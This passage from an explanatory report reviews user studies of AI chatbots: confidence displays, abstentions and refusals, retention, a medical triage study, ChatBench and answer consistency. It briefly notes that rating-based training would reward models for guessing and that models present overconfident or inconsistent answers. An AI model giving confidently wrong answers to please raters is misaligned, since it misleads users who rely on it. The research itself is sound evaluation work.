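The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. This has some support, because people with the diagram checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In the group without marks, that difference was not statistically significant.

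Even so, none of the marks made participants significantly more accurate. Their final answers were correct 65.7% of the time without marks, 64.8% with marks on words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the bar. The bar lowered participants' confidence in their own answers by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the diagram lowered it by about 0.3.

One likely reason is the quality of the scores. The researchers deliberately kept them typical of current methods, which are often overconfident, and readers get no warning when a wrong answer is marked as fairly certain. Checking wasn't always enough either. One participant who described searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got only half of the questions right. The three displays also differed in layout and in how the scores were produced, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the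 differences in results. The diagram, for instance, added a structured summary of the argument.

Users may need help both finding doubtful passages and deciding what to do about them. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the concern about each and suggests what the user could do about it. Eighteen people tried both the tool and a display that showed only confidence cues, with limited time or effort available for checking. They checked more efficiently with the tool and reported a lower workload. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small.

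### Telling people the overall accuracy

A developer could also tell users how often the system is right. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust in a system. Poelitz and colleagues report that, in a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, a model's stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether a prediction was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

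People who can't check a system's answers can't observe its accuracy, so a published figure may be all they have to help them decide whether to use it at all. In the puzzle study, for example, only 36% of the moves were right, and anyone who knew that would have had good reason to question every one. The figure should be precision when answering, because a user who knew only GPT-6 Astra's percent correct on *AA-Omniscience* would trust its answers too little. But no average can help users decide which individual answers to trust.

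Showing confidence for each answer avoids this problem, but users also need a better source to consult when confidence is low. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people saw a confidence score for each prediction. They accepted high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, as they should, but their decisions did not improve. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them.

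### Advice after an abstention

When a system sometimes abstains, people may also treat its answers differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's message and could then switch.

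One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other group read beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

The abstentions were random and the advice always pointed to one of the two good options, so the advice was equally sound in both groups. The experiment therefore measures people's reaction to the abstentions alone. In real use, an abstaining system should give better advice because it withholds its weaker answers, and people might accept more of its advice for that reason.

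Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with abstentions. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with abstentions. The effect of abstentions differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016 with statistical controls).

The drop among the others is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate with controls is a 4.8-point fall (standard error 4.1), so the true effect could plausibly range from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The drop was significant in one additional analysis, limited to 228 participants who had made at least one poor first choice early on (p = 0.020). Abstentions may therefore make less confident users less receptive to advice, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

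The abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. On decisions where these participants had first chosen a poor option, acceptance was similar before the first abstention, or the equivalent point in the other group, at 60.6% with abstentions and 56.7% with constant advice. Afterwards, it was 67.2% with abstentions and 41.4% with constant advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of comparing each recommendation with their own judgement. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, 2.1 on a five-point scale instead of 2.6. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

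Another possible explanation is that the advice may have irritated confident people. On two of the middle decisions, the AI recommended that the constant-advice group take the other good option, even if their first choice was already good. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but that group had only 55 self-rated experts, so they could have missed a modest effect.

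Accepting more advice also helps only if the advice is good. In an exploratory analysis, self-rated experts made better final choices when the AI had sometimes abstained, relative to the effect on other participants. With an assistant like the one in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which was wrong half the time, the same openness to advice would have led people to accept more wrong answers.

### How people rate a refusal

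People don't like being refused an answer. Nahar and colleagues asked 599 adults in the United States to rate 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants saw either no refusals, two or four. In each group, half of the remaining replies were right and half were wrong.

Participants were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they could partly tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" had an average satisfaction rating of 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, the rating with a reason was 1.4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for guessing.

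People can dislike a particular refusal without thinking less of the system as a whole. Nahar and colleagues combined ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness with people's intention to use the system again. The combined score didn't differ significantly between systems that refused none, 11% or 22% of the questions.

The one exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who gave a higher overall rating (by 0.4 points out of 5) to the system that never refused to answer. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The users most likely to be put off by abstentions may therefore be among those who would benefit most from them.

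Refusals did not make the remaining answers seem more accurate. Wolczynski and colleagues similarly found that abstentions didn't significantly change how much confidence the self-rated experts had in the AI's advice, compared with other participants. But abstaining did not improve the remaining answers in either experiment, so participants had no reason to trust them more. System B's abstentions do make its remaining answers more reliable, and users might learn to value that, but only if they could discover it.

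An unsure system can also ask a question, as in OpenAI's example of the blurry pill bottle. Models rarely do this unprompted. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

Users prefer an assistant's questions to its refusals, but the questions can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or finding an apartment. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, such as a budget limit.

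People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted errors more often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, even though the assistant had followed the preferences they gave. These questions were about taste, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that asks for the name of a drug because it can't read the label. But a user could easily take a helpful question as a sign that the answer will be right.

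### Do users leave?

Developers have a commercial reason to worry about abstention, since people who keep reading "I don't know" may switch to a system that always answers. Satisfaction ratings can't show whether people actually switch. Nahar and colleagues' participants had no personal need for the answers, and even the highest refusal rate in the study was well below that of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions.

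AVA, the World Bank's research assistant, answers questions about economic development from the bank's own reports. If they don't support an answer, it says so, explains why and suggests another way to ask. Karnatak and colleagues studied its use by more than 2,200 people between May and August 2025. AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of queries when it had only about 50 reports, and on fewer than 10% after its library grew to more than 4,000 in July.

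Over the whole period, 26.6% of users came back at least once. Karnatak and colleagues consider that comparable to, or better than, the usual rate for productivity apps. But the figure combines AVA users from before and after the library grew, so it can't show whether abstentions drove anyone away. Comparing the two periods wouldn't settle this either, because the later version also had far more information.

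A little evidence suggests that a system can abstain and still keep its users. In the study's final survey, 24% of the people who had used AVA said they had also used another AI service in the previous week, compared with 80% of those who had not yet been given access. The researchers suggest that AVA may have replaced other services. But by then AVA was abstaining on fewer than one query in ten, and the people who chose to use it may have differed from the rest.

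Interviews with 20 users included both favorable and unfavorable responses to abstentions. One user found them useful for spotting gaps in the research and called "I don't know" half of the answer. Another turned to AVA after getting false information from ChatGPT. But two users saw abstentions as a limitation of the system, and one of them said that if the abstentions continued, "I'm just going to go and use Google." People who gave up after their first abstention were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

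A better test would randomly vary how often the same system declines to answer, then record which users return and where the others go. Where they go matters as much as whether they leave. A user with an appeal deadline who calls the court instead is well served, even though the developer loses a visit. A user who switches to a chatbot that guesses may not be well served.

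## Judging answers by what happens to the person who relies on them

A system's replies alone don't show what people do after it answers or abstains, so to find out, a tester has to score people's decisions. The tester gives one group of people some questions and the AI system, and gives a similar group the same questions with whatever they would otherwise use. The tester then records what people in both groups finally decide and puts a value on each decision. The difference between the two groups' average values shows how much the system helped or harmed its users.

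### Systems A and B with users

System A, as before, gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, while System B gives 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Suppose users accept 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, roughly as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. These rates are only illustrative, because people asking about a lease may be more or less trusting than people solving puzzles. Let an accepted right answer be worth 1 and an accepted wrong answer −c, and count abstentions and rejected answers as 0. Over 100 questions, the systems are worth

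- System A: 0.93 × 60 − 0.80 × 40 × c = 55.8 − 32c
- System B: 0.93 × 50 − 0.80 × 10 × c = 46.5 − 8c

System B is better when 24c > 9.3, that is, when an accepted error does more than about 0.39 times as much harm (c) as an accepted right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal (c = 1), B has a net value of 38.5 and A has 23.8.

With a net score, the two systems tie at a penalty of 1/3. To account for whether users accept the answers, we multiply that break-even penalty by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. If people accept both equally often, it stays at 1/3, so a net score ranks the systems correctly for users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It would be 0.53 for the group that Shaw and Nave paid and gave feedback, who rejected more of the wrong answers. People who are better at catching errors lose less by using a system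 that guesses.

So far, users with no answer to act on have done nothing. The next table shows how many of the 100 questions end in a right or wrong decision when users can turn to a fallback instead. In the second and third rows, they use the same fallback whether the system abstained or they rejected its answer. In the last row, they ask another chatbot only the questions B abstained on. That chatbot has the same knowledge as A and always answers.

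| What users do next | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 8.0 | B if c is above 0.39 |
| Use a source that is right 95% of the time | 67.4 | 32.6 | 89.7 | 10.3 | B |
| Act on a guess that is right 20% of the time | 58.2 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 44.4 | A |
| Ask a chatbot that always answers | 55.8 | 32.0 | 55.8 | 32.0 | Neither |

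As with a single answer, when users always act on some answer, how much harm an error does doesn't affect which system is better. B is better if the fallback is right on more than about 28% of the questions users take to it. Those questions may be harder than most.

In the last row, B's abstentions don't help its users, because they get guesses elsewhere instead. A developer could reduce that risk by having the system suggest a better source when it abstains.

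### A medical test with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared UK adults who had an AI model with those who did not. The 1,298 participants each read up to two of ten scenarios about a health problem at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had independently listed the relevant conditions.

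The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who relied on their usual sources, did significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds, and about as well at choosing what to do. Having a chatbot therefore brought no measurable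 benefit on these scenarios.

Much of what the models knew never came up in their conversations with participants. The table compares what each model did when given the full scenario with what it did when a participant described the problem.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, full scenario | Mentioned one to the participant | Right course of action, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
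| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, as real life does. People without medical training can't always tell which symptoms matter, so a doctor would ask about the ones they left out.

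Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than the models' suggestions as a whole. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

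The models made mistakes too. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers gave credit for a list of conditions if any one of them was relevant and did not penalize wrong ones. This part of the study therefore has the same weakness as percent-correct grading, because an extra guess could raise a participant's score but never lower it. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so the effect was probably small. The choice of action is closer to what matters for a patient, and participants with chatbots did no worse on it than the control group.

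### Why exams and simulated patients gave the wrong impression

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it can't test whether a model will ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention, or whether the patient will pick the right suggestion from the model's reply.

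Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people did, even though they seem a more promising substitute because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and claim no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores for each scenario only weakly predicted real people's choice of action and did not predict how well people named conditions. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

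All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October that year. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, doctors wrote somewhat better treatment plans with newer AI, including GPT-5.4, but doctors know which details to give and can recognise a poor suggestion.

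Expert grading of newer chatbots leaves the same gap. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 22 questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery to five public chatbots in May. Of the 110 replies, 107 got the top mark for agreement with medical guidelines. The recommended reading level for patients is sixth grade, but even the most readable chatbot's replies averaged above eleventh grade. No patients took part, so we can't tell from the near-perfect marks whether a patient would have understood the advice or known what to do next.

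### The same questions with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned an existing benchmark into a user study. The study used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In the main study, 650 people answered some of the questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. The researchers also put each question to each model 50 times without a user.

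The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people could go straight to the chatbot. It lists the scores of people who answered alone separately for each model because the samples differed slightly.

| Questions | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
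| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

These results are much better for chatbots than those of Bean and colleagues. GPT-4o clearly helped people in mathematics and physics, though they usually did worse than the model did alone. In a version where people first answered each question without help and then used a chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. One likely reason the results were better than Bean and colleagues' is that these questions were multiple choice, so users could simply pick the option the chatbot recommended.

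GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 9 points when people answered with their help, and by 5 when those people tried the question first. Someone deciding whether a small model that runs on a phone is good enough might well choose differently after seeing the smaller gap. A model's accuracy when answering alone was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match.

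Only 34% of the conversations fit the assumptions behind a benchmark, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the model answering and the user accepting the answer. To see what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the user didn't choose it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users had often asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number.

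Users also sometimes reached the right answer with a model on questions it almost never answered correctly alone. In nearly half of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so asking a question differently can evidently improve a model's answer as well as worsen it.

### What an average hides from someone who comes back

A person who uses a chatbot every day also needs to know whether it will give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of those questions, which range from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the replies for accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

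Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. In a handful of cases, though, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". Some replies presented outdated information as current, and several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often these problems occur, but they show that someone who asks only once can get a worse answer than the same chatbot gives on another day.

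*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measured how consistently 18 models answer easier questions. It used 544 prompts that most people can handle, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so their failures came more from unreliability than from a lack of ability.

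These percentages don't estimate error rates on everyday questions. The test included the first prompt in each group only if it produced at least one error from a panel of five models, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception. But small error rates add up for regular users even on ordinary questions. With a system that is right 98% of the time, someone who asks 50 unrelated questions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

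Two systems can have the same average score but spread their errors very differently. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes results for models that answered each of 226 questions about satellite images three times. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash had almost the same average score, but their answers changed between right and wrong at different rates. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times | Average |
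|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 154 | 49 | 23 | 80.7% |

Someone who asks once does about equally well with either model. Someone who asks the same question three times and acts only if all three answers agree would get an answer to act on more often with Astra, but that answer would be right more often with DeepSeek. Even if a model that was wrong all three times always repeated the same wrong answer, DeepSeek would be right on 87% of the questions where its answers agreed, compared with 84% for Astra. DeepSeek's answers disagree more often, which warns a careful user about possible errors that a repeated wrong answer would hide.

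A stable average doesn't show that individual answers are stable or right. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' total scores on questions about managing projects varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. It also warns that a model can consistently make the same mistake.

Averages can hide differences between groups of users too. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a study from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), tested six chatbots on same-day news from six regional BBC services in February 2026. The best chatbot scored 95.6%. The six chatbots averaged between 88.9% and 91.3% on five of the services, but only 79.3% on the Hindi one. A Hindi speaker who chose a chatbot by its overall score would expect it to be more accurate on Hindi news than it is.

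### Cost, participants and blame

User studies are slower and more expensive than automatic tests. The delay is a bigger problem than the payments to participants, because developers release new models faster than researchers can design, run and publish a study. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks, but their results appeared more than a year later. They paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and Chang and colleagues paid 650 participants $5 each plus small bonuses. These sums leave out the researchers' time and that of the seven doctors who prepared the medical scenarios.

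Detecting small differences also takes many participants. With 600 responses per group, a five-point difference in how often people choose the right course of action could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, a tester would need about 9,600 responses per group. User studies are therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a medical chatbot helps its users at all, but a poor way to rank a dozen similar models.

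The results depend on who takes part and what they see on the screen. Paid volunteers imagining a headache may be less careful than people who have one, or calmer and better able to describe it. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that people would put questions in their own words. This probably widened the gap between the model alone and the model with users, since pasting in a whole exam question would have given results closer to the model's own. Automatic tests have a similar problem, because many use a developer's programming interface instead of the public chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) addresses this problem.

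A developer may reasonably object to losing marks because a user ignored good advice. Someone choosing a tool hardly needs to know whose fault a bad decision was, but a developer trying to improve the tool does. Recording separately what the user told the system, what the system replied, and what the user did shows where the problem arose. In the medical study, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell from about 95% when the system had the full scenario to about 69% in conversation, and then to at most 34.5% in participants' answers. A system that asked better questions could recover some of the first loss, and a clearer recommendation might recover some of the second. Comparing the results with a control group also keeps a tester from blaming the system for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

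### What could stand in for a user study

The easiest improvement is to let the model answer as it would in a chat. Many multiple-choice tests require a single letter. On Chang and colleagues' questions, the model's accuracy when limited to a letter differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the model reply freely and then extracted its answer, the difference fell to 10 points. This method requires no users, but it still assumes that people state the whole question.

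Recorded messages can supply more realistic questions. Both research teams have published their conversations, so a tester could send the incomplete opening messages to a new model and check whether it asks for the missing information. The later messages are less useful because the original users were replying to a different model. To estimate acceptance, the tester could show people a fixed set of the new model's replies and ask what they would do, as Poelitz and colleagues did with recorded moves. The tester could then combine those acceptance rates with the model's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as in the calculation above for Systems A and B.

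Simulated users are the most tempting substitute for real ones because they can run thousands of conversations overnight, but without special training, their answers vary too little. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave the same answer to reworded versions of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models simulating them always gave the same answer. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgement, leading models were more confident than people and varied less in their judgements. The models tended to fail on the same experiments, so switching to another company's model is unlikely to help.

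Training a simulated user on real conversations helps. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants and tested it on questions they had held back. The correlation between the simulator's results and those of real people rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. But Llama's accuracy when tested alone, with no simulated user, had a correlation of 0.61 with people's results. For Llama, the simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than that of this much simpler test, although its scores were closer to people's actual scores.

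To validate a measure that doesn't require a user study, a tester would have to use it to predict the results of such a study before running it. The study should use new questions, new participants and at least one model that played no part in building the measure. Chang and colleagues tested their simulator on held-out questions but with the same two chatbots, so their results don't show whether it would work for a third. The measure should also predict the results better than the model's accuracy without users does, since otherwise the extra work adds nothing.

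Which results the tester tries to predict also matters. A measure could predict people's overall accuracy but not how often they act on a wrong answer instead of looking elsewhere. In medicine, it should also distinguish someone who calls an ambulance for a cold from someone who stays home with bleeding around the brain. For this reason, Bean and colleagues reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, and they found that people in every group tended to underestimate it.
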